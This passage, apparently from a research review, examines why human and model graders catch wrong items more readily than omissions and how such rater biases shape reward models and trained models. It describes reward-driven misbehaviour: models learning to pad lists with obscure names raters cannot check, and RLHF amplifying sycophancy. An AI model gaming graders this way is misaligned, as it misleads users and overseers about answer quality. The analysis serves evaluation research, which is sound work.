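Before the correction, GPT-5.1 caught over-inclusions only about 1.5 times as often as omissions. After it, the model did clearly better on over-inclusions than on omissions for both kinds of list. On the mechanical lists, this can't be because the missing words were obscure, since the model was given all 15 candidate words. An earlier run of the same test gave differences of 28 and 4 points on those lists, in the same order but with somewhat different sizes.

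This subtraction can overcorrect, so GPT-5.1 probably did find some real gaps. But it also added words to more than half of the complete lists, so its additions gave a developer little reason to believe that a list was incomplete.

The same model had an F1 of 0.93 when it judged whether candidate words fitted the rule one at a time, but only 0.67 when it had to list all the fitting words itself. Finding an omission is more like listing, since the reviewer has to produce the missing word. With reasoning turned on, the model's F1 for listing rose to 0.98. A reviewer that reasons before answering might miss fewer omissions, though this part of the experiment tested writing lists rather than reviewing them.

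Chen and colleagues also describe a school-assessment product they operated, in which models wrote the answer keys for fill-in-the-blank questions and then reviewed them. A commercial grader attributed 316 failures to omissions from the keys and 33 to over-inclusions. Over successive rounds of review, over-inclusions fell and omissions rose, as one would expect if the reviewers mostly noticed what was in the keys and overlooked what was missing. The grader evidently could report omissions. But when it regraded the open-format items it had failed, it failed only a quarter of them again, so Chen and colleagues treat the ten-to-one ratio as a sign that omissions were more common, not as a measure of how much more common they were.

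### Judging clinical notes

Fox and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in graders of clinical notes. They used 495 pairs, each a clean note and a copy with one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

The researchers built eight graders from one model in OpenAI's GPT family by varying three choices. The instructions covered either accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness. The grader answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note once, or eight times with the results combined.

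Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing facts, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

Half of these graders had no instruction to look for omissions, so their low scores partly reflect their instructions. But the four that were told to check for completeness still scored only 0.54 to 0.63. Fox and colleagues also tested a grader from their own production system, whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". If the grader detected omissions but didn't penalize them because of this line, deleting it would improve its score. Instead, paired discrimination on omissions fell from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 0.556, still far below the 0.886 that the grader scored on added or altered facts with its original prompt. The grader's main problem therefore seems to be that it fails to detect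 omissions.

The gap is also large when the grader sees one note at a time, as it would in practice. The simplest grader, which checked accuracy once and answered yes or no, flagged 84 per cent of the notes with an added or altered fact. It flagged only 9.6 per cent of the notes with an omission, barely more than the 8.9 per cent of clean notes it flagged. When instructed to check for completeness, the same grader flagged 40 per cent of the notes with omissions but also 32 per cent of the clean notes. Like the largest Qwen model, it became much more likely to report omissions but only slightly better at identifying which notes had them.

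Three features of the benchmark may affect the size of the gap. More than half of the 202 errors of inclusion were altered facts, such as a changed dose, which are closer to swapping a right item for a wrong one than to adding an extra item. In 143 of the 293 omission pairs, a fragment or restatement of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note. When nothing remained, the best of the eight graders scored 0.69, compared with 0.63 across all omissions and 0.94 for added or altered facts. All the added and altered facts also came from an earlier version of the benchmark, while most of the omissions were new. When Fox and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the new omissions, the gap grew slightly.

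Fox and colleagues found the same pattern when they reran two of the eight designs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two graders scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts, but 0.55 and 0.68 on missing ones. The better grader flagged about 20 per cent of the notes with omissions and only 2 per cent of the clean notes. It missed most omissions, but its reports were much more informative than those of the GPT-family graders. Models therefore vary in how well they notice omissions, even if they all notice them less reliably than added or altered facts.

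### When the model has the original beside it

A reviewer may miss an omission because they don't know what should be there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) rules out that explanation by giving the model both the original document and an edited copy. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, models found inserted material with an F1 of 86 to 99.5 per cent, depending on the type of document. Their scores were on average 56.9 per cent lower when they had to find what was missing.

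Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism a language model uses to give weight to relevant parts of its input. A deleted passage leaves nothing in the copy to attend to. When the researchers put markers where the text had been, the models recovered much of the lost performance. This supports the explanation, but a grader can't use the markers, because whoever inserts them must already know where the gaps are.

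Fox and colleagues also discuss other work on clinical graders. They report that DeLucia and colleagues (2026) also found that graders judged completeness at or slightly above chance, but did not test them on extra content. Fox and colleagues also cite four 2026 papers on grader reliability, led by Dahlberg, Hussain, Bergman and Vachhani, and say that one result among them points the other way. The asymmetry is therefore common in the tests so far, but not universal.

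### What an answer key changes

A grader with an answer key can look up each required item instead of trying to think of what might be missing. For one of their graders, Fox and colleagues had a model extract about 62 facts from each consultation transcript and then check whether the note covered each one. The score was the share of facts covered. The extracted facts served as an answer key, although no person had written or approved them.

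This reversed the asymmetry. Paired discrimination was 0.817 on missing facts and 0.665 on added or altered ones. The reversal comes mostly from how the score is calculated. An invented fact doesn't change the number of required facts the note covers, so it can't lower the score. An altered fact can lower it, because the correct version is missing. The asymmetry can therefore reverse even if the grader is no worse at recognising false statements.

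A second grader, which answered a checklist of about 25 items drawn from the transcript, did not show the reversal. It scored 0.647 on omissions and 0.744 on added or altered facts. So the effect depends on the key and on how the grader uses it.

Giving a model an answer key is not enough by itself for it to detect omissions well. In another test, Fox and colleagues added a checked list of facts to a grader's prompt but still asked for a single score for the whole note. The grader's paired discrimination on omissions rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. The figure was 0.786 when a grader had to return a separate verdict for every fact on a similar list. *AbsenceBench* fits this result, because its models had trouble finding what the copy lacked even with the complete text available.

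A key can also make a grader too strict about omissions. A rule that flagged any note missing even one of the 62 extracted facts flagged 98.7 per cent of the clean notes. Clinicians deliberately leave some things out of good notes. A key for a list question could cause the same problem if it included every borderline item, such as every country that grows any coffee.

For list questions, the grader needs to look for each item of the key in the answer, and for each item of the answer in the key. The prompt in *DeepSearchQA* asks for both comparisons. A grader that makes only the first comparison measures recall.

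The grading method could decide whether answer A (eight of the ten correct items, with no errors) or answer B (all ten plus two wrong ones) scores higher. If a grader without a key detected errors at the 14B model's rates and took off a point for each one it detected, it would deduct an average of 0.3 points from A and 1.7 from B, leaving aside false alarms, and would usually score A higher. If the same model scored coverage against a key and made no mistakes, it would give A 0.8 and B 1.0, so the developer would get the opposite label.

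### People and models with the same answer key

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) compared how medical experts and a model grader judged answers with the official answers in view. The 743 answers came from four AI models responding to multiple-choice exam questions that had been turned into open ones. The experts accepted 220 answers and the model accepted 270. Cohen's kappa was 0.65, which is substantial agreement but leaves many differences.

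To find out what causes such differences, Lasik and colleagues examined 74 answers on which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven model graders. They excluded three because the official answer was out of date, and a senior physician looked for patterns in the other 71.

In 14 of these, the answer addressed the expected point but also included unnecessary material that contained an error. The experts rejected all 14, and all seven model graders accepted them. In two cases the only error was a wrong term presented as a synonym for the right one, which is close to a list with one extra item. Lasik and colleagues conclude that the model graders tended to accept an answer once they found the expected information, while the experts penalised important errors wherever they appeared.

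The results for missing detail are less clear. Twelve answers were less specific or complete than the key. The experts accepted eight and rejected four, so the model graders were stricter on eight and more lenient on four. After the researchers excluded one expert whose judgements on the control questions differed from the others', seven such answers remained, and the experts had accepted three of them. These results do not suggest that a key makes models consistently stricter than people about omissions.

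Models may also follow the answer key too closely. Another 20 answers addressed a reasonable reading of the open question that differed from the official answer's. The experts accepted 19 of them, all of which the model graders had rejected. Without the excluded expert, only seven of these cases remained, but the experts had accepted all seven. If graders treat lists the same way, a model that compares every item with the key might reject a correct item missing from it, while a knowledgeable person would accept that item. The same model would overlook false extra items if it checked only for the expected ones.

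These cases can't show how often model graders overlook errors in extra material. The researchers chose only cases where an expert and the models disagreed, which excludes errors that both caught. The physician who sorted the cases had also seen the experts' decisions and comments, and counted only errors that could have influenced a decision, which makes the result of 14 out of 14 less striking. The answers were to medical exam questions, and most were not lists.

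The coverage scores for clinical notes and these exam answers both suggest that an answer key can make model graders lenient about false items added to a list. But the first result comes largely from a scoring formula and the second from a small, selected sample, so neither is a good basis for predicting how every grader with a key will treat lists.

### What the models can't tell us about people

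None of these results shows that human raters notice over-inclusions more readily than omissions. Based on the results for physicians, Fox and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may be characteristic of machine graders, but they did not test people on their own notes.

*AbsenceBench* also proposes a cause that is specific to how language models process text. The experiments on omission neglect and fault diagrams found that people have difficulty with absence too, but their difficulty may have other causes and differ in size. A person can reread the question, look something up or stop to count the items.

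Many of the tests had the models answer without reasoning first, so the results are a poor guide even to how the same models would perform if allowed to reason. When Fox and colleagues let one of their graders reason at length, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Its performance on added and altered facts also rose, and the gap between the two widened, though this test included only 20 pairs with added or altered facts.

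High agreement with human labels doesn't show that a model shares people's biases. Suppose a developer compares a model's labels with human ones on 1,000 pairs of answers, and only 100 involve a choice between an omission and an over-inclusion. The model could disagree with the human raters on all 100 and still agree with them on 90 per cent of the whole set.

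## How do biased list grades change reward models and trained models?

A bias that most raters share passes into the reward model, and further training can strengthen it. Both effects follow from the mathematics of the usual training method. The trained model's lists may then become too short or too long, depending on how often raters notice missing and extra items and whether they give credit for items that only look right. The closest experiments each test one part of this process, and none had people grade lists for extra and missing items.

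### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

Suppose answer A lists eight of the ten correct items and nothing else, while answer B lists all ten plus two wrong ones. Raters who noticed every error would split evenly between them. If a fifth of the labels come from raters who are too rushed to look for omissions, and these raters choose A 65 per cent of the time, A wins 53 per cent of all comparisons instead of 50.

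Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a general formula for this kind of shift:

observed preference = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the preference without the bias, f is the share of labels that the bias affects, and δ is how far it moves them. In the example, 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.53. Collecting more labels reduces the random error, from about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 labels to 0.16 with 100,000, but not the bias, so the developer becomes more certain of the wrong figure.

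Raters who work to the same guidelines and deadlines may also make the same mistakes. These shared mistakes reduce the information in the labels without changing the average shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters each give one label, work in groups of 200, and have a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, their labels are worth only about 48 independent ones. These values are illustrative, and the paper proposes a hypothesis about raters under sustained stress without any data from raters, but the arithmetic applies to any shared bias.

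High agreement between raters doesn't rule out bias. Suppose four in five raters miss two omissions in list A and choose it over list B, while one in five finds them and chooses B. Two raters picked at random agree 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for raters who split evenly, so the biased group looks more reliable. If the developer takes the majority vote of five raters, A wins 94 per cent of the time. If the developer drops raters who often disagree with the majority, it will remove the ones who looked for omissions.

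### What the reward model learns

Developers usually train a reward model with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of pairwise contests into scores. The probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards, r₁ and r₂:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a reward gap of 1.2 gives 77 per cent and a gap of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, without using the correct answer to the question.

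This has the same form as the regression for estimating a rater's penalties. If the labels imply penalties of 0.9 for each over-inclusion and 0.3 for each omission, A's reward is 1.2 higher than B's. If other raters' choices implied the reverse penalties, the same procedure would fit them just as well, and B's reward would be 1.2 higher. The reward model learns whatever relative penalties the labels imply. It also can't distinguish raters who dislike wrong items from raters who didn't notice A's omissions.

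The gap depends on what share of raters chose A, not on how strongly they preferred it. If 99 per cent of raters find A very slightly better, the gap is 4.6, nearly four times as large as when 77 per cent strongly prefer it. A mild bias that all raters share can therefore affect the reward more than a strong bias that divides them.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a related result about two groups of answers. The paper studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the proof would apply equally to short and long lists. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, one group gets a higher average reward precisely when the raters' average log-odds favour it. The log-odds are log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another, so a nearly unanimous preference counts for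 much more than a narrow one.

This average can go against the majority of votes. Suppose ten short lists each compete with the same long list. Nine of them win 60 per cent of their comparisons, but the tenth contains an obvious mistake and wins only 1 per cent. The nine have log-odds of 0.41 each and the tenth has −4.60, so the average is −0.09. The short lists therefore get a lower average reward than the long one, even though they win 54 per cent of all comparisons.

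A real reward model never fits perfectly, but Shapira and colleagues show that it still learns a bias that is large enough. For example, suppose the reward model's predicted preferences are off by 2 percentage points on average, and all the actual and predicted preferences lie between 10 and 90 per cent. If the average log-odds are above 0.22 (a preference of about 56 per cent), there must be a reward gap in the same direction.

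The reward model also has to recognise errors from the text alone. If it can't tell which films won a prize, it may learn a cue that tends to accompany errors. For instance, if long lists in the training data contain more wrong items and raters grade those lists lower, the reward model could learn to give long lists lower scores, even those with no errors. This is an inference from how such models learn, not a finding from a study of lists.

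### How training amplifies the bias

In the last stage of training, the language model learns to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before. In the ideal case, the result has a simple form. If λ is the strength of the penalty and Δr is A's reward minus B's, then:

new odds of A against B = old odds × e^(Δr / λ)

Suppose the model wrote A and B equally often before training, and the reward gap is 1.2 because 77 per cent of raters preferred A. With λ at 1, the trained model writes A in 77 per cent of the cases where it writes one of the two. With λ at 0.5 it writes A in 92 per cent of them, and with λ at 0.1 it almost never writes B. The rushed raters' small bias, which moves the preference from 50 to 53 per cent, creates a reward gap of only 0.12, but with λ at 0.1 this is enough to move the model from 50 to 77 per cent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk caution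 that the change in a real model also depends on its capacity and the training procedure.

Some systems instead write several answers and return the one with the highest reward. Suppose a model writes a short list only 10 per cent of the time, but the reward model always ranks short lists above long ones. If the system writes 16 answers, it returns a short list 81 per cent of the time. Neither method can amplify a behaviour that the original model never shows.

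Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and return the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the returned answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had earned the higher average reward, and less often on the others.

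This is good evidence that a tilt in the reward model changes a system's answers in the predicted direction. It doesn't show that raters caused the tilt, because the experiment began with finished reward models and didn't measure the preferences behind them. Shapira and colleagues proved the link from raters to rewards mathematically, assuming unlimited data.

### When does it pay to list a doubtful item?

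A model in training can give answers other than A and B, and it can learn how sure to be before it lists an item. An item's chance of being correct must exceed the *inclusion threshold* for listing it to raise the expected grade. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that the reward model correctly predicts the raters' average grade and that each item affects the grade separately.

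The threshold depends on five numbers:

- a is the credit for an item that looks right.
- b is the penalty for a wrong item that the rater notices.
- c is the penalty for an omission that the rater notices.
- q is the chance that the rater notices a wrong item.
- m is the chance that the rater notices an omission.

Suppose an item is right with probability p. If it is right, listing it earns a and also avoids an average penalty of mc for leaving it out. If it is wrong, the rater notices with probability q and deducts b. Otherwise, the wrong item looks right and earns a. Listing the item therefore raises the expected grade when:

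p(a + mc) + (1 − p)((1 − q)a − qb) > 0

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (qb − (1 − q)a) / (q(a + b) + mc)

If the top of this fraction is negative, it pays to list every item, however doubtful.

The table shows the thresholds for two raters when b and c are both 1. A fault-finding rater only deducts points (a = 0). A crediting rater also gives a point for each item that looks right (a = 1).

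| Wrong items noticed (q) | Omissions noticed (m) | Fault-finding rater | Crediting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.80 | Every item pays |

A fault-finding rater who notices everything teaches the model to list any item that is more likely right than wrong. If the rater notices 80 per cent of the wrong items but only 10 per cent of the omissions, the threshold for listing an item rises from 50 to 89 per cent. The model then learns to leave out items that it is 85 per cent sure of, because the rater rarely marks it down for omissions.

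With the same noticing rates, the crediting rater's threshold is 0.35, which is close to the 0.33 for full detection only because two effects nearly cancel. Overlooking omissions raises the threshold, while overlooking wrong items lowers it, since the rater gives each unnoticed wrong item a point. If the rater notices only 40 per cent of the wrong items, they raise the score on average, and the model scores highest by listing every item it can generate.

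With equal credits and penalties, grades reward over-listing whenever the rater notices fewer than half of the wrong items. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught at most about a third of the errors of either kind. Raters who did no better and gave credit for plausible items would teach a model to over-list, even if they had no noticing bias.

Raters who would rank answers identically if they noticed every error can also diverge when they miss some. Suppose one rater gives a point for each right item and deducts one for each omission, while another gives no credit and deducts two. With full detection, they rank answers identically. But if both notice 80 per cent of the wrong items and 10 per cent of the omissions, their thresholds are 0.35 and 0.80 respectively, because a rater can credit any item on the list but can penalise an omission only after noticing it.

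To see how these thresholds affect a list, suppose a model can generate 25 candidate items for a question. Six have a 95 per cent chance of being correct, four have 70 per cent, five have 40 per cent and ten have 10 per cent. On average, 11.5 of the candidates are correct, and no correct items exist outside these 25. The F1 scores in the table are for many such questions pooled.

| Rater | Wrong items and omissions noticed | Items listed | Right | Wrong | F1 |
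|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-finding | 80% and 10% | 6 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Fault-finding | All | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| Crediting | 80% and 10% | 15 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Crediting | 40% and 10% | 25 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 0.63 |

The model in the top row leaves out half of the correct items, and the model in the bottom row lists more wrong items than right ones. Both were trained on grades from raters who notice wrong items more often than omissions, so this bias alone doesn't determine whether lists become too short or too long.

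Real raters also notice some wrong items more easily than others. Suppose a crediting rater catches 90 per cent of the famous wrong items, 30 per cent of the obscure ones and 10 per cent of the omissions. The threshold for including a famous item is then 0.42, but adding an obscure item raises the expected score however likely it is to be wrong. If the model can tell famous items from obscure ones, it will learn to pad its lists with names that raters can't easily check.

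Nobody appears to have measured these five numbers for people who grade lists. The calculation shows how the errors could arise, but not which one a particular company's raters will cause.

### The threshold that maximises F1

Scoring lists by F1 also rewards a model for including only the items whose probability of being correct is above some threshold. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that if the model's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is half the highest F1 it can achieve.

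A short derivation explains the result. If L is the number of items listed, C is the number that are right and S is the size of the full set, then F1 = 2C / (L + S). Listing another item with probability p of being right adds 1 to L and, on average, p to C. Over many questions pooled together, this raises the score if:

2(C + p) / (L + S + 1) > 2C / (L + S)

This simplifies to p > C / (L + S), which is half the current F1. In the example with 25 candidates, the best possible F1 is 0.792, so the threshold is 0.396. The items with a 40 per cent chance of being right barely qualify.

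The threshold that maximises a model's F1 is half its best F1, and F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed 0.5. The fault-finding rater's threshold of 0.89 is too strict to maximise any model's F1. The crediting rater's 0.35 is ideal for a model whose best F1 is 0.70, slightly too lenient for a better model and too strict for a worse one. A model whose best F1 is 0.4 should list items with only a 20 per cent chance of being right. Lipton and colleagues point out that a model that can't distinguish right items from wrong ones gets its best F1 by listing everything, which they consider undesirable when few of the candidates are right.

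For F2, the same derivation gives a threshold of one fifth of the best score, so F2 encourages even longer lists. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a model can follow either rule without exact probabilities, as long as it ranks the items in the right order and cuts the ranking at the right point.

### Length and list format in real reward models

The clearest measurements of how reward models pick up preferences from human labels concern the style of answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, the human labels favoured it 65.5 per cent of the time.

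Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested four reward models trained on Skywork, along with three commercial models acting as graders. For each of five features, including length and list formatting, they had a language model rewrite one answer to each of 100 questions, exaggerating that feature while changing as little else as possible. The models preferred the version with list formatting 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time.

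Three people also judged each pair. On list formatting, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of the pairs, the lowest rate for any of the features, as one would expect if they had learned the preference from people. The increase from 65.5 to 89.5 per cent doesn't show that training amplified the preference, because the test pairs differed in little besides layout, while the answers in Skywork differed in many other ways. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on altered data, the models' preferences changed, which supports the view that training data can cause such biases.

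The results for vagueness are harder to attribute to raters. A vague answer makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested this. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may be penalized less often in the training data because they are harder to prove false. Similarly, in the threshold calculation, adding a wrong item carries little penalty if raters rarely notice it. But the people in this test liked vague answers much less than the reward models did, so the models may have learned the preference from some other pattern in the data.

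None of these results shows how a reward model would score A and B. A preference for length would favour B, and a preference for list formatting would favour neither. The longer answers in the test added words and detail to an existing answer, not items to a list. A reward model that gives long sentences higher scores may still give a list a lower score for an extra wrong name.

RewardBench 2 (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a set of questions called Ties. Each question asks for one answer but has several right ones, such as the colours of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large differences among the right ones. A reward model that scores indigo far below red might also mark down a list for including an obscure but correct item. However, because each response gives only one answer, Ties doesn't test how a reward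 model weighs an extra item against a missing one. A developer could test that by scoring a complete list, the same list with a wrong item added and the same list with a right item removed.

### Training on flawed answer keys

Chen and colleagues provide strong evidence that errors in a grading standard can damage a trained model, although their experiment had no human raters. They used *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a fixed rule replaces the reward model. Their rule rewarded only answers that appeared in an answer key.

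One experiment trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to give one word with a particular meaning. The training was identical except that one copy used answer keys from WordNet and the other used keys that a larger Qwen model had written. Of the 2,400 model-written keys, 2,157 lacked at least one word that WordNet accepts.

The questions in a second experiment asked for a whole number that fits a rule, such as a number between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or by 5. A computer can list every correct answer to these questions, so the reference keys were complete. The test questions used different rules from the training questions, so the model could not memorise the answers.

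| Task | Share of correct answers in the model-written keys | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training on model-written keys | Accuracy after training on reference keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 51% | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% |
| Numbers | 93% | 88.8% | 95.3% | 97.2% |

The model-written keys lowered scores by 18.5 percentage points on synonyms and 1.9 on numbers, and scores were lower in all six repetitions of each experiment. The synonym result may be too high, because Chen and colleagues scored both copies against WordNet, which is incomplete and which one copy had trained on. The number task doesn't have this problem, so its estimate is more trustworthy, but its model-written keys were much more accurate than the synonym keys.

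Most of the harm on synonyms seems to have come from wrong words in the keys, even though the keys lacked about half of the accepted ones. The model mostly gave common words, which were usually in the keys, so only about 12 per cent of its correct answers went unrewarded. Before training, about 26 per cent of the rewarded answers were wrong by WordNet's standard. This fell only to 18 per cent after training on the model-written keys, but to 4 per cent in the copy trained on WordNet's keys. The results didn't confirm Chen and colleagues' prediction that training would suppress correct words missing from the keys.

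Larger models did no better. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters scored 23 to 32 points lower after training on the same keys than after training on WordNet's. The largest model's accuracy fell from 74.0 per cent before training to 70.1 per cent afterwards. A developer who had only the flawed keys couldn't measure this loss, because the keys would mark the same wrong answers as right.

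These experiments show cause and effect, since only the keys differed between the copies. They support the idea that a grader with a faulty standard passes its faults on to the trained model. But the model gave one answer at a time, so it could not learn to write shorter or longer lists. Applying the result to human raters and whole lists is therefore an inference.

### Incomplete and overlong lists from trained models

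Trained agents produce both kinds of list error, but the errors have several possible causes. The table gives results for five of the ten systems that Gupta and colleagues tested on *DeepSearchQA*. The figures for partly correct answers are the remainder after subtracting the other three classes.

| Agent or model | Complete, with extra items | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 10.3% | 13.7% |
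| GPT-5 Pro | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9.9% | 20.8% |
| o3 Deep Research | 11.7% | 23.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 4.2% | 21.2% |

All ten systems gave more partly correct answers than complete answers with extra items. Raters who rarely notice omissions could have caused this by teaching models to write short lists, but the agents may also have been unable to find every item. Some partly correct answers also contain wrong items. All ten systems date from 2025, so newer ones may have different rates.

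Gupta and colleagues describe some failures that have little to do with raters. In one, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that should have contained all the data, but its tools were limited, and it stopped after reporting that it couldn't open the file. In another, it found the right list of botanists but left in extra names because it didn't filter out those who failed to meet the question's conditions.

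The results also vary between attempts. When Gupta and colleagues increased the number of attempts from one to eight, the Gemini agent's share of fully correct answers rose from 67.18 to 85.71 per cent. Extra attempts would probably help less if the agent's errors all came from a fixed habit of listing too few or too many items.

Gupta and colleagues call it hedging when an agent finds every correct item but adds low-confidence ones. Some hedging is a sensible response to their F1 scoring, however. If the Gemini agent's average F1 of 0.819 were the best it could achieve, it would score highest by listing any item with more than about a 41 per cent chance of being right. The threshold is approximate because the benchmark averages F1 over separate questions instead of pooling them, and it doesn't apply to questions with a single answer.

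To test whether training itself changes the length of lists, Chen and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 before and after it was trained to follow instructions. They used lists that follow from a mechanical rule, and the complete answers averaged 4.89 words. Given the same prompt, the original model listed 8.50 words and the instruction-trained version listed 6.78, but their F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.384 and 0.382. With the chat format it was trained on, the instruction-trained version listed 5.49 words and its F1 rose to 0.417.

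Training therefore made this model's lists shorter, as would be expected if raters focused on finding faults. But the lists were still longer than the correct answers, so training hadn't made the model too reluctant to list items. Chen and colleagues compared only the finished versions and didn't separate the effect of human preferences from that of other training. Imitating example answers that people wrote might have shortened the lists even if no rater had penalised a wrong item.

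## What reduces the distortion?

The best-tested way to help raters notice omissions is to list what a complete answer should contain and then check for each item separately. The tests used model graders, and one version of the method made them worse at catching wrong content. Other remedies include giving raters more information, deciding in advance how much weight to give omissions and wrong content, and adjusting the reward model afterwards. Each remedy addresses a different bias, and some create new ones.

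### List the expected items, then check each one

A grader asked whether anything is missing has nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues replaced that question with many smaller ones. In one method, a model reads only the transcript of a medical consultation and lists the important facts, about 39 per note. A second step removes unsupported and duplicate facts and rates the importance of the rest. The grader then checks whether the note being graded contains each fact, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is missing.

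Fox and colleagues' other method puts every step in a single prompt. A program that rewrites prompts and keeps the better-scoring versions produced an instruction to list the facts and check them one by one. The prompt had little effect until they let the model reason at length before answering. The model scores the note out of 10 in each of three runs, and the system flags the note if at least two scores are below 10.

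| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Paired discrimination on added or altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best grader without a list | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.939 |
| List and check in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.661 |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.978 |

Even the single prompt missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps, but it gives a score without an explanation. The separate steps identify the missing fact, so a reviewer knows what to look for. However, they check only whether expected facts are present, so a developer using them would need another check for wrong content.

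How a grader combines its verdicts also matters. Clean notes contained 95.3 per cent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 per cent, because missing one fact out of 38 barely lowers a note's coverage. On a held-out set, flagging notes with low coverage caught 7.6 per cent of those with omissions. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6 per cent, with the same verdicts and false-alarm rate.

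Neither method's threshold worked on real notes. When Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, the false-alarm rate rose to 22.4 per cent for the separate steps and 44.2 per cent for the single prompt. Real notes leave out more of the consultation than the test notes did, and some of these false alarms may be genuine omissions that an earlier review had rejected. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2 per cent of notes with verified omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2 per cent. The best grader without a list caught 29.9 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 9.8 per cent, so the single prompt's remaining advantage was mostly fewer false alarms.

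Human raters could use the same method to reduce a noticing bias, by listing the items a good answer should include before they read the answer. A plausible answer can make it harder to think of what it lacks, as the shortened diagram of car faults did. The method was tested on models, so its benefit to human raters is an inference. It can't help a rater who doesn't know the items and has no source for them.

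### When itemised grading adds little

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage in grading item by item. One of their tests used 48 biology questions, each with between 1 and 22 criteria. The simpler method gave a model all the criteria in one prompt and asked for an overall score. The itemised method asked about one criterion at a time and added up the yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows how far each method's scores were, on average, from three biologists' grades, as a percentage of the scale.

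| Model grader | One prompt | Itemised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |

Itemising helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, though most of the differences could be due to chance. In a second test, on agents that ordered DNA sequences, itemising increased the average error for all five models. Dev and colleagues recommend a single prompt by default and suggest trying the itemised method with small models or long lists of criteria.

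The graders in the clinical tests had to compile their own list of what an answer should contain, whereas Dev and colleagues gave their graders the experts' criteria under both methods.

This doesn't fully explain the difference, because even with a list of facts, the clinical graders caught omissions much better when they had to give a separate verdict on each fact. The remaining conflict may come from how the two teams measured success. RAND measured how far the total grade was from the experts' grade. With 20 equally weighted criteria, failing to notice one omission changes the grade by only 5 per cent, and if the grader also overlooks an item that is present, the two mistakes cancel. Fox and colleagues measured whether the grader caught the omission. A single prompt may therefore be good enough for an approximate grade but not for finding omissions.

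RAND also had three research assistants with little training in biology grade the same 48 answers using the experts' criteria. Their average error was 18.7 per cent, so the criteria didn't make them grade like experts. No group graded without the criteria, so the test can't show how much the criteria helped.

### What a reference, a count or a pooled list reveals

A reference set reduces a noticing bias, though not a weighing bias, if the rater checks it against the answer in both directions.

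Providing an expected count takes less work and can reveal errors before the rater checks any items. If the question has ten correct items, answer A's list of eight must leave out at least two, and answer B's list of twelve must include at least two wrong ones. But the count would not reveal the errors in a list of ten with seven right items and three wrong ones.

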